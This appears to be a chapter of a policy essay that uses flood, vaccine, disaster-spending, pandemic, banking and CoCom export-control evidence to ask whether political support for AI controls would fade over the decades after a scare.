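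A cycle seems to last longer the more strongly the event gripped the public, which suggests that support based on a scare would fade sooner than support based on mass deaths. An official defending the counterterrorism budget in 2011 could mention a date that everyone in the room remembered. The head of the AI agency in 2040 would have to describe something that nearly happened ten years earlier, perhaps inside a data centre the public has never seen.

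### The half-life of a flood

Flood researchers have put forgetting into an equation. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, modelled an imaginary town beside a river. The town's awareness of flood risk, M, jumps after each flood by an amount that depends on the damage. Between floods it decays according to

dM/dt = −μM,

where μ is the loss rate, the fraction of the remaining awareness that disappears per year. The solution is M(t) = M₀e^(−μt), where M₀ is the awareness just after the last flood. The half-life, the time it takes for awareness to fall by half, is ln 2/μ, or about 0.69/μ.

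If support for AI controls follows the same equation with a half-life of ten years, μ is about 0.069, and half the original support is left in 2040 and a quarter in 2050. Nobody knows the true rate for AI, or even for floods. The flood modellers chose 0.05 a year as a plausible assumption, which gives a half-life of about 14 years. In *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues tried rates from 0.015 to 0.24 in a later version of the model.

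| Loss rate per year | Half-life | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 3 years | 9% | 1% | almost none |
| 0.069 | 10 years | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.015 | 46 years | 86% | 74% | 55% |

If a legislature renews the controls only while support is above 40% of its peak, they last about 13 years when support halves every ten years and about 61 years at the slowest rate of decline in the table. People who draft AI controls often want them to last 20 years or more. Whether that is realistic depends heavily on how fast support fades, which nobody has measured.

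The shape of the curve is also uncertain. A constant half-life means that forgetting continues at the same proportional rate, but studies of individual memory often find a steep early loss followed by a much slower one. People's memories of the 11 September attacks, for example, became inconsistent within a year and then changed little over the next nine. If political support follows this pattern, an arrangement that survives its first few years may do better than the equation implies.

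In the flood model's basic simulation, raising the levees after a flood halves the shock, because people feel that somebody has dealt with the problem. The levees then prevent the smaller floods that would have reminded residents of the danger. In one run, the town cannot afford levees until around year 700 and suffers frequent, moderate floods. After it builds them, awareness falls, the town moves closer to the river, and floods become rarer but much more destructive. The modellers present this as an educated hypothesis about how such towns behave, not a forecast for any particular place.

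Real towns show some of the same behaviour. At Occhiobello, on the river Po in Italy, the population grew as people raised the levees, until a levee failed in 1951 and the river flooded the area. People then built higher levees, and growth resumed. But people cope better with a flood when the last one was recent. The Meuse flooded to a similar height in 1993 and 1995, and the second flood did much less damage.

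In a survey cited by Di Baldassarre and colleagues, Scolobig and colleagues interviewed 400 people who lived in flood-prone areas. Of those interviewed, 90% said that earlier floods were the main reason they were aware of the risk, and only 5% mentioned official information. This is discouraging for an agency that hopes to replace experience with publicity. With AI, the public would have no experience of a catastrophe to draw on, so people would have to rely mostly on official information to be aware of the risk.

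### Nine centuries of settlements

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, tried to measure how long communities in medieval and early modern Bohemia remembered floods. They studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods, and measured how high each new settlement stood above the nearest river or stream. In the first generation (25 years) after a flood, founders chose higher ground than before. In the second, new settlements were back to about their pre-flood height, and there was no further trend in the third and fourth.

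The researchers conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. Stories passed down by word of mouth lack the emotion that makes a memory last, and younger people may not be interested. The Czech University of Life Sciences Prague, where the research took place, links the finding to New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965, the governor of Louisiana vowed that nothing like it would happen in the state again, but Hurricane Katrina struck 40 years later.

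This evidence is unusually good because it records what people did over many generations, but it has weaknesses. New settlements also moved uphill in a comparison region with less danger of repeated flooding, and by more than they did near the Vltava, the main river in the study. News of the floods may have spread that far, or people may have moved uphill for an unrelated reason. The share of new settlements inside the flood zones did not differ significantly before and after floods. Settlers might also have remembered the danger and decided that daily access to water was worth a disaster every century or two.

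The study also can't show how quickly caution fades within a generation, because it groups the settlements into 25-year periods. The flood equation gives roughly the same result with a loss rate of 0.05, which leaves 29% of awareness after 25 years and 8% after 50. A somewhat faster or slower rate would fit about as well.

If the memory of a danger lasts as long as its witnesses, that would be fairly good news for AI controls at first, because most adults who lived through a scare in 2030 would still be voting in 2040. But officials might be the only people who witnessed the scare directly. Everyone else would have read about it, so their memory would be second-hand from the start.

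### Why vaccination falls when disease disappears

Vaccination is a closer parallel to AI controls than levees are, because vaccination and AI controls both need continuing cooperation from people who can't see what they prevent. *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) models how that cooperation rises and falls.

In their model, parents occasionally compare their own choice about vaccination with another parent's. If the other parent chose differently and seems better off, they may switch, and the larger the apparent gain, the more likely the switch. Vaccinating has a perceived cost, c_v, which includes any feared side effects. Not vaccinating carries a perceived risk, which is proportional to the number of current cases, L, and to the cost of falling ill, c_i. The gain from vaccinating is therefore m·c_i·L −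 c_v, where m turns the number of cases into a perceived chance of infection. The share of parents who vaccinate, x, changes at the rate

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(L − ω).

The term x(1 − x) appears because parents switch only when one who vaccinates meets one who does not. The constant κ sets the speed of the process, and ω = c_v/(m·c_i) is the number of cases at which parents are indifferent between vaccinating and not vaccinating. Vaccination spreads when cases are above ω and declines when they are below it.

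The full model replaces the recorded cases with a standard model of an epidemic. Leaving aside infections that arrive from abroad, it has the form

dS/dt = b(1 − εx) − βSI − bS

dI/dt = βSI − (γ + b)I

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(I − ω).

S is the share of the population that can still catch the disease, and I is the share that has it. Births and deaths occur at rate b, the vaccine protects a fraction ε of the children who receive it, the disease spreads at a rate set by β, and patients recover at rate γ. More vaccination means fewer newborns who can catch the disease and therefore fewer cases, which makes vaccination look less worthwhile.

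If the disease disappears, I is zero and the third equation is negative for any perceived cost above zero, so vaccination falls however high it was. In this model, a voluntary programme can't keep a disease away permanently unless parents think the vaccine has no cost. This is the simplest form of the self-undermining process that people fear for AI controls.

Unlike the decline in the flood equation, this one starts slowly, because there are few non-vaccinating parents to imitate, and then speeds up. Suppose 95% of parents vaccinate, the disease has gone, and κω is 0.1 a year (an invented figure). After ten years 87% still vaccinate, after twenty 72%, and after thirty 49%. If support for AI controls spreads from person to person in this way, a poll in 2040 could look reassuring just before the steepest part of the decline.

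Bauch and Bhattacharyya tested the model on two vaccine scares in England and Wales, over the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s and over the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine from 1998. In both, uptake fell for four or five years and took many more to recover. The model fitted these data well. Versions that left out either imitation or the response to disease fitted the whooping cough data much less well. A version that left out both fitted comparably well, but only when the researchers let the perceived risk of the vaccine follow a very flexible curve. The data therefore support the idea that visible disease affects uptake, but do not prove it.

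When the model was fitted to the whooping cough data up to 1977, it could not forecast what followed. After the first large outbreak, in 1978, it forecast vaccine uptake and cases fairly well for the next ten years. Before that outbreak, nobody could have known how parents would respond to one.

Both declines began with widely reported claims that the vaccines were harmful. The claims did more damage because parents were weighing a frightening story about the vaccine against a disease they hardly ever saw. For AI controls, the equivalent might be a widely shared story about a cancer drug that patients would already have if the limits had not slowed the research.

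### What measles adds

The return of measles to the United States is another recent test. Widespread vaccination had stopped the disease from spreading continuously there by 2000 (Goodman, 2026, *After 26 years, the US has lost its measles elimination status*), but the country lost its elimination status in November 2026. It had by then recorded more than 5,400 cases that year, over twice the total for 2025 (CBS News, *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status*). Vohnoutka (2026), in *After 26 Years, U.S. Loses Its Measles Elimination Status, Report Says*, attributes the return to low vaccination rates and international spread.

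This fits the first half of the model's cycle well. Measles became rare, some parents stopped vaccinating, and it returned. The evidence is less clear for the second half, in which outbreaks persuade parents to vaccinate again. Cases more than doubled in a year, so any recovery in vaccination had not yet been large enough to stop the spread. But vaccination also took years to recover after the English scares, and case numbers only indirectly measure what parents are doing. Political arguments about vaccines may also have affected vaccination rates, regardless of how much measles people saw.

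When vaccination falls too low, some children become seriously ill and a few die, but vaccination can recover, even if slowly, because the vaccine still works and parents can change their minds. A catastrophe from AI might leave no one able to restore the controls. Three of the speakers whose arguments *Why They Disagree* analyses call failures of AI safety irreversible. In terms of the model, the number of cases might stay at zero until it jumps to a level from which there is no recovery.

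If AI systems occasionally caused real but limited damage, the accidents would regularly remind the public of the danger, and support for controls might stabilize, much as disease outbreaks renew support for vaccination. This works only if the small accidents resemble the large one the controls are meant to prevent. A series of hacked databases might keep people worried about hacking without making them more worried about losing control of an AI system. Controls strict enough to prevent the small accidents too would also remove the reminders, as levees do when they stop small floods.

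### Concern about AI before any handoff

Polls can measure initial concern about AI, but not whether support fades after a government takes control of the most capable AI, because no government has done so. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports this poll together with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% of whom agreed with the same statement. The two figures don't show a decline, because students at one university don't represent American voters.

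Agreement also differs from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with their other concerns. People can tell a pollster that preventing extinction should be a priority without giving anything up. At the budget hearing in 2040, the legislator would want to know how many voters would choose the AI agency over a tax cut or a new hospital.

Companies' annual reports give a longer series. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 2.8% of the reports it examined mentioned AI as a risk in 2020 and 41.2% in 2025. Incomplete figures for 2026 point to a further rise. The largest jump, from 9.8% to 30.4%, came in 2024, which the study describes as the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT. Companies were reporting risks they thought investors should know about, which could include a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice, so the figures are weak evidence about fear of catastrophe,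 though they suggest that AI risk was becoming a more ordinary subject.

Public attention can also rise suddenly without a disaster. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a surge in September 2026 after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. A resignation is a much smaller event than the scare imagined for 2030. It is too early to know how long the surge will last, but polling on the same questions for a few months would be a cheap way to get a first measurement of the half-life of public attention.

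All this evidence comes from a period when people could see AI rapidly becoming more capable. A successful limit would remove that reminder of the danger too. If the most capable system in 2040 were much like the one in 2031, the public would have neither a catastrophe nor visible progress to worry about.

### Complacency in a simulated race

One study comes closer to observing what happens after governments act on AI. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Signals in the Noise* as finding that early policy attention to AI safety is vulnerable to complacency after governments take their first actions. On that basis, they warn that a body set up to detect uncontrolled AI systems might struggle to keep its political backing.

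The evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which small teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three people who had run the games each listed what they had learned, then grouped their answers together in a session led by a fourth author. They had written records for 17 of the games.

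They write that it "sometimes happens" that governments take strong action on AI safety early in a game and later turn to other goals. They infer that real governments might do the same, and might only re-engage after a warning shot. They don't say in how many games this occurred, and none of the headings for their twelve recurring patterns mentions it. The three had helped to design the game, and they acknowledge that this could have pushed the stories in particular directions. Their claim that this "sometimes happens" is much weaker than the finding that Bollinger and colleagues report.

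The rules may also have contributed. Each team could take only two policy actions per turn, a limit the designers introduced to make attention scarce. To act on AI safety again, a government had to give up something else. Real governments face the same choice, so the observation still has some value, but the game would produce some drift even if every player remained worried.

The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, or four to five hours each on average, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. If these players moved on from AI safety within an afternoon, it is unlikely that they had forgotten the danger. They probably still believed in it but had found something more urgent to do.

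## Why governments cut prevention once a crisis is over

A government can cut prevention even when its ministers and voters still believe in the danger. Suppose a finance minister has to save $5 billion before an election and can cut either hospitals or the AI agency. Patients would notice the hospital cut within months. Cutting the agency would weaken inspections and, in this invented example, raise the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Over a four-year term, the risk would rise from about 4% to about 8%, so the minister would have about a 92% chance of leaving office with the money saved and no visible damage.

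A minister who wants to strengthen the agency has to take the money from other programmes or taxes now, while the benefit comes later and consists of something not happening. *Lesson‐Drawing from New Zealand and Covid‐19* calls this kind of foresight "arguably a mug's game", partly because any political reward is likely to go to a successor.

### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward prevention. They combined county results from the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal disaster spending. They checked whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of that spending in the three years before the election, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

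Relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. Presidents spent accordingly, with the federal government averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

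Preparedness seems to have been a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 saved per dollar. Including savings in later cycles, discounted for interest and the ageing of the projects, raises the estimate to about $15, with a margin of error from roughly $3 to $27. This is an average, so the next project funded would probably save less than those the government had already chosen.

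Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The credit goes to a later president | Projects started and finished within one term | Still no reward |
| Voters remember only the last year | Spending in the final year compared with three years | Similar results |
| Voters don't notice small projects | Larger projects | Still no reward |
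| Voters prefer money paid to individuals | Direct payments compared with shared relief, such as clearing debris | Only direct payments won votes |

Delayed benefits and lost credit alone don't easily explain these results. Voters ignored preparedness even when the same president could claim full credit for it, and they also ignored shared relief, such as debris removal, that anyone could see. They may have been rewarding payments to individuals more than they were neglecting prevention. That explanation is no better for AI controls, which don't pay voters anything. The tests could not show how much it mattered that voters can't see the disasters prevention averts, or whether news coverage mattered.

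Voters may have rewarded one prevention programme. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. In 2000, the Democrats' vote held up 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that something else could explain the difference. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, and the programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

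### Why a sensible voter might punish prevention

Even voters who are not short-sighted may re-elect politicians who spend too little on prevention. In Gailmard and Patty's formal model (*Preventing Prevention*, 2019), fully rational voters know about the underspending, re-elect these politicians anyway, and would punish any who spent more.

The model in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) works because voters don't know politicians' motives. They also know less than politicians about whether prevention is necessary, and a corrupt politician can profit from prevention spending. Starting a big programme therefore makes a politician look more likely to be corrupt. As a simplified example, suppose that 20% of politicians are corrupt and always start big programmes, while honest ones do so only when the danger is serious, a quarter of the time. Honest politicians who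 start a big programme then also make up 20% of all politicians (a quarter of 80%), so half of those who start one are corrupt. A voter who sees a big programme should prefer an unknown challenger, who has only a 20% chance of being corrupt. Honest politicians anticipate this and start fewer big programmes, so voters have even more reason to suspect the politicians who still do.

Some experimental evidence supports this. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory game in which leaders knew the cost of preventing a disaster and could exaggerate it to the other players. When leaders stood to gain from exaggerating, players trusted them less and contributed less. The experiment had only thirty students, but a similar suspicion is familiar in AI policy. Critics often accuse the leading companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain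 rules that keep competitors out, and they could also accuse an agency of exaggerating it to protect its budget.

Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about invisible benefits. In their model, a disaster will strike with probability p unless the politician acts. If the politician acts, there is a chance y that nobody ever finds out whether it was necessary. A politician who does nothing loses the election if the disaster strikes, with probability p. One who acts loses only if the danger was not real and the public finds out, with probability (1 − p)(1 − y). Acting is therefore safer whenever

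p > (1 − y)/(2 − y).

If the public always learns the truth (y = 0), the politician acts only when the risk is above 50%. If the public learns it one time in ten, the threshold falls to about 9%, and if it never does, any risk at all is enough. The politician is protected because people can't see what would have happened without the action, as were managers who paid for too many year 2000 repairs.

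This depends on voters giving politicians the benefit of the doubt when the truth stays hidden, and on voters judging the policy alone. If they consider what the choice reveals about the politician's competence, even a well-informed politician ignores the evidence and either always acts or never does. Voters are probably most generous just after a scare, when the danger still seems likely, so the model may describe how governments adopt controls better than what happens to those controls ten years later.

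### Voters who say they want prevention

Many Americans say they want prevention when researchers ask them. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, whereas the federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Respondents who read that preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more on average. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to how people divided the money.

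Bechtel and Mannino emphasise the opposition they found. More than 30% of respondents were against a local flood dam or indifferent to it, although the question did not mention any other use for the money. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, read the same results as evidence of broad support, which they also found in their own surveys. In 2021, 69% of their respondents would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% would put relief first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

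Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Voters approved 82% of the eleven disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put to them between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures. But eleven is a small sample, and some of the votes were held soon after a disaster. In the surveys, support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, about twice as much as support for relief. Most people still put prevention first, but the decline fits the worry that support fades.

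The simplest explanation for the difference between these findings and the election results is that survey respondents know what the governor did and voters usually don't. Relief arrives while reporters are covering the disaster, but a reinforced levee seldom makes the news. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

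Another possible reason is that voters doubt preparedness works, which seemed to matter more than objections to paying for it in Hartmann's experiment in southern Malawi. People chose between imaginary candidates who had handled a flood differently. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief.

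This is more encouraging for levees than for AI controls. Southern Malawi floods almost every year, so voters can see which villages stay dry. The survey questions also included a clear statement that the money prevented something, which the legislator at the 2040 hearing doesn't have.

### Few who pay and many who benefit

The opponents of a control are often much better organised than the people it protects. Suppose that each year AI controls cost three companies $10 billion each and save 300 million people an average of $300 each in expected losses. The benefits are three times the costs. But each company can sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars on lobbyists and lawyers, while a citizen with $300 at stake can hardly justify spending a weekend on the details. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups with a small stake per person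 tend to organise badly, because each member can leave the work to the others.

The imbalance grows with time. Legislators who were afraid to side with the companies just after a scare may do so once public attention has faded, and the companies still employ lobbyists who know the law in detail. An obscure amendment that raises a threshold may be enough to weaken the law, without the lobbyists having to win a public argument about whether AI is dangerous. Gilens and colleagues suggest that governments neglect disaster prevention for a similar reason, because officials respond more to small, vocal groups than to broad but quiet support.

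Organised interests can also keep prevention going, though not always the most useful kind. In 2021 The New York Times reported that, for most of the previous decade, nearly half the budget of America's emergency medical stockpile had gone on anthrax vaccine from a single manufacturer. Masks had no comparable advocate, and the stockpile ran short of them in 2020. AI controls might acquire similar defenders, such as firms that sell monitoring equipment or licensed developers who welcome the barrier to newcomers. These groups would defend the controls they profit from, which might not be the ones that keep people safe.

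### The mild pandemic of 2009

Pandemic preparedness shows most of these pressures. When a new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world in 2009, governments bought vaccine for a severe pandemic, but the pandemic turned out to be fairly mild. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the waste of public money and the unjustified fear. In Fishman and Klunover's terms, the politicians had acted and the public had found out that the danger was small.

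The criticism was partly fair. The French order was far too big in hindsight, and governments could have written contracts that were easier to cancel. But nobody knew in the spring of 2009 how deadly the virus would be, and it was not harmless. A later estimate put worldwide deaths in its first year at about 150,000 to 575,000. Critics saw the response as an overreaction, but an expert committee that reviewed it for the World Health Organization (WHO) warned in 2011 that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

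Over the next decade, governments let much of their preparation lapse. France had about a billion surgical masks around 2010 and just over 100 million at the start of 2020. The United States released about 85 million N95 respirators, a more protective type of mask, from its stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them. Federal grants that help states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. In 2018 the White House dissolved its directorate for global health security, although officials described this as a merger.

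Complacency made the Californian, US federal and French programmes easier to cut, but it was seldom the only reason. After 2006, California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and 50 million respirators. In 2011 it stopped paying to maintain them, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. The state then had a budget deficit of about $26 billion, so its leaders may have understood the danger and still preferred to keep schools open. Money was also tight at the federal level, where Congress had capped spending. The French government had moved responsibility for some masks to employers.

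Malhotra, writing for Good Authority during the COVID-19 pandemic, blamed the United States' poor readiness largely on the incentives that the 2009 study had found. Those incentives seem to be part of the explanation, but money was not the only problem. An international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both then suffered heavy losses. Later research that corrected for age and uncounted deaths found that better-prepared countries generally had fewer deaths, but the United States was an outlier. Bussell (2025), in *Shocks and Politics*, argues that governments prepare when their leaders are motivated and the state is capable. Since the United States had the capability, this suggests that its leaders lacked the motivation.

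### COVID-19, complacency and backlash

Governments spent trillions of dollars on the COVID-19 emergency and much less on preventing the next pandemic. The European Union created a health emergency authority in 2021 with €6 billion for six years, and in 2022 donors set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed a preparedness plan costing about $65 billion. Congress funded little of it, but did create a permanent White House office for pandemic policy, which opened in 2023.

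By mid-2025 that office had no staff, according to press reports. In March 2025 the US health department had cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to states and other recipients, saying it would stop spending on "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago". A court later blocked the cuts for the states that sued. In August the department ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. The US withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. Congress, however, rejected most of the deep cuts the White House wanted for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2026.

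Forgetting does not explain all of these decisions. The grant cuts come closest to complacency, the belief that the danger has passed and the money is no longer needed. But some of that money was for the emergency itself, and it is reasonable to end such spending afterwards. The mRNA cancellations look more like backlash, which is anger at the measures. Vaccines had come to symbolize what people resented about the pandemic response. The United States likewise complained that the WHO had handled COVID-19 badly.

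Backlash can also come much sooner. By September 2021, while the pandemic was still killing many people, at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health authorities. This was largely because many people thought officials had closed schools and businesses for too long, not because they had forgotten the disease. The critics had a good case on some points, such as the length of school closures.

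Complacency and backlash call for different responses. Reminding voters of the danger might help if they have forgotten it, but could make matters worse if they remember the controls and hated them. In that case, the agency would do better to drop the most resented measures or show that it can admit mistakes. AI controls could provoke a backlash even without a catastrophe, for example if inspectors leaked trade secrets. If the agency used polls only to find out whether support had fallen, it would not learn which problem it had.

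Some cuts had neither of these causes. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income so that it could spend more on defence. That aid pays for some disease control abroad. The WHO, short of money after the American decision, set its 2026-27 budget at $4.2 billion, 21% less than it had first proposed.

Governments were meanwhile negotiating stronger international rules. In May 2025, WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement, with no votes against and 11 abstentions. They left the hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, to an annex due in May 2026. The agreement takes effect only once 60 countries have ratified it. Governments had started negotiating in 2021, when the pandemic dominated politics, and were still settling the terms after several had begun cutting the budgets that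 would pay for them.

### Bank rules after 2008

Banking shows organised opposition more clearly, because the companies that bear the cost of the rules stay in business and keep lobbying. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on American banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks complained that the rules treated them like Wall Street giants, and in 2015 the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress to raise the threshold. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, with votes from both parties, though the Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

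The complaint had some merit. A bank with $60 billion in assets is unlikely to bring down the financial system, and complicated rules cost a mid-sized bank more, relative to its size, than a large one. But Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

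The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, listed the bank managers' failure to handle basic risks as the first cause. Supervisors had been slow to see the problems and slower to force the bank to fix them, leaving 31 warnings open. The review also cited the looser rules that followed the 2018 law and a policy change that made supervisors less assertive. According to the review's calculations, under the earlier rules the bank would have fallen about 9% short of its required reserve of easily sold assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

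That does not prove the old rules would have saved the bank. Finding a shortfall only helps if supervisors act on it, and these supervisors had already let other warnings go. Stress tests at the time were mostly based on a recession with falling interest rates, so a stricter test might still have missed the danger. The change in attitude may have mattered as much as the change in law, and it is harder for outsiders to notice. An AI agency could similarly keep all its legal powers while its inspectors learned not to use them.

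The failure, one of the largest in American banking history, did renew interest in stricter rules. In July 2023 regulators proposed making the largest banks hold about 19% more capital to absorb losses. The banks responded with a large advertising and lobbying campaign, and in September 2024, eighteen months after the failure, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said a revised plan would cut the increase to 9%.

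## How the end of the Cold War dissolved Western export controls

American banks had to persuade only one government to loosen the rules on them, but when several countries run a control together, each has to hold back its own companies and trust the others to do the same. Starting in 1949, the United States and its allies managed this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. They closed it in March 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union broke up.

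CoCom is probably the closest precedent for an international limit on AI, because it covered profitable technology that private companies made, and governments had to keep deciding that the danger justified the lost sales. It is also hard to judge, because the original danger did go away.

### Three lists and a veto

CoCom was not based on a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. A staff of about 20 worked in an annex to the American embassy in Paris, and delegates met every week in a basement room (Lipson, 1999, *The Reincarnation of COCOM*).

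The members agreed on three lists of restricted goods, one each for weapons, nuclear technology, and dual-use industrial goods (those with both civilian and military uses). A government needed the other members' consent to let a company sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2006) points out that this gave each member a veto over the others' sales, and that the United States was the most likely to use it.

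The veto protected governments that kept to the rules. Suppose a French and a German company both make a machine that the Soviet navy wants. If France refuses to sell and Germany takes the order, the navy still gets the machine and the French refusal has only helped a competitor. A French government that expects this has little reason to refuse. If France can veto the German sale, both companies lose an order, but the navy doesn't get the machine.

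Some companies broke the rules anyway. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new and much quieter propellers. Investigators then found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery.

CoCom seems to have prolonged the West's technological lead, but Lind and Mastanduno think it is hard to say by how much. The official who directed the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson concluded in a study of Soviet technology imports that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. But the Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it did obtain, so the West might have kept much of its lead without any embargo.

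### A shared enemy and competing exporters

CoCom's members never agreed on how strict to be. The United States usually wanted tighter limits, while France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more interested in making exports easier. They tolerated these differences because they all feared the Soviet Union.

American pressure is another possible explanation, since Western Europe depended on American aid when CoCom began. But Lipson cites research by Mastanduno suggesting that the allies never believed the threat to cut off that aid, because the United States wanted Europe to recover more than it wanted the embargo. The governments' views converged largely because of the Korean War. The United States pushed for broader controls whenever the Soviet Union looked more threatening. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington urged its partners to restrict even personal computers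 with ordinary commercial uses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embargo costs an ally $2 billion a year in lost sales and that the ally values the extra security at $3 billion. It will complain about American vetoes but stay. If the enemy disappears and that value falls to $500 million, the ally will want to leave, even if it still believes the embargo works as well as ever. It need not have forgotten anything, and its new estimate of the danger may be correct. This differs from the preparedness paradox, because CoCom's members thought the Soviet threat had been real and had ended.

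However, an alliance can survive the loss of a shared enemy. NATO had the same enemy as CoCom and survived. Part of the reason may be that governments could reduce the cost of NATO membership by cutting their armies, whereas CoCom members had to keep turning away customers. The arrangement that replaced CoCom solved this problem by requiring much less of its members.

### How the members closed it

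Accounts differ on who first proposed closing CoCom. The American delegation to its successor traced the decision to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while a journalist whom Lipson cites reported that Germany had demanded it once the Soviet Union broke up. The United States favored closing it because it thought the embargo was holding back market reforms in Russia and the conversion of Russian arms factories to civilian work. Many members also felt the United States dominated CoCom, and they worried about losing business in an increasingly global economy.

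The United States, traditionally the strictest member, was already loosening the rules. Hansard (1993), the record of the British Parliament, shows that American delegates proposed weaker controls on computers on 30 September 1993 and that the other members agreed on 5 October.

On 16 November, in The Hague, the members agreed to close CoCom by 31 March 1994. A British minister told Parliament the following week that there was broad agreement to start a new arrangement at the same time, but that the details "remain to be decided" (Hansard). They were still undecided when CoCom closed on 31 March. In the meantime, the members kept using its lists under national discretion, meaning each country decided its own export licences and none could veto another's. Some called this period "NoCom".

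Russia was the main obstacle to a successor to CoCom. The European governments would not start without Russia, and the United States would not admit Russia while it was selling weapons to Iran. In June 1995 Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, and the United States dropped its objection. In July 1996, 33 countries agreed on the final terms of the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Arrangement's own history, its control lists and exchange of information took effect on 1 November, 31 months after CoCom closed.

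National discretion became permanent under Wassenaar, whose members agree on common lists and tell each other about certain sales and refusals. If one member refuses to sell a sensitive item and another approves an essentially identical sale within three years, the second must notify the others within 60 days. In the earlier example, the French government would be notified that Germany had taken the order.

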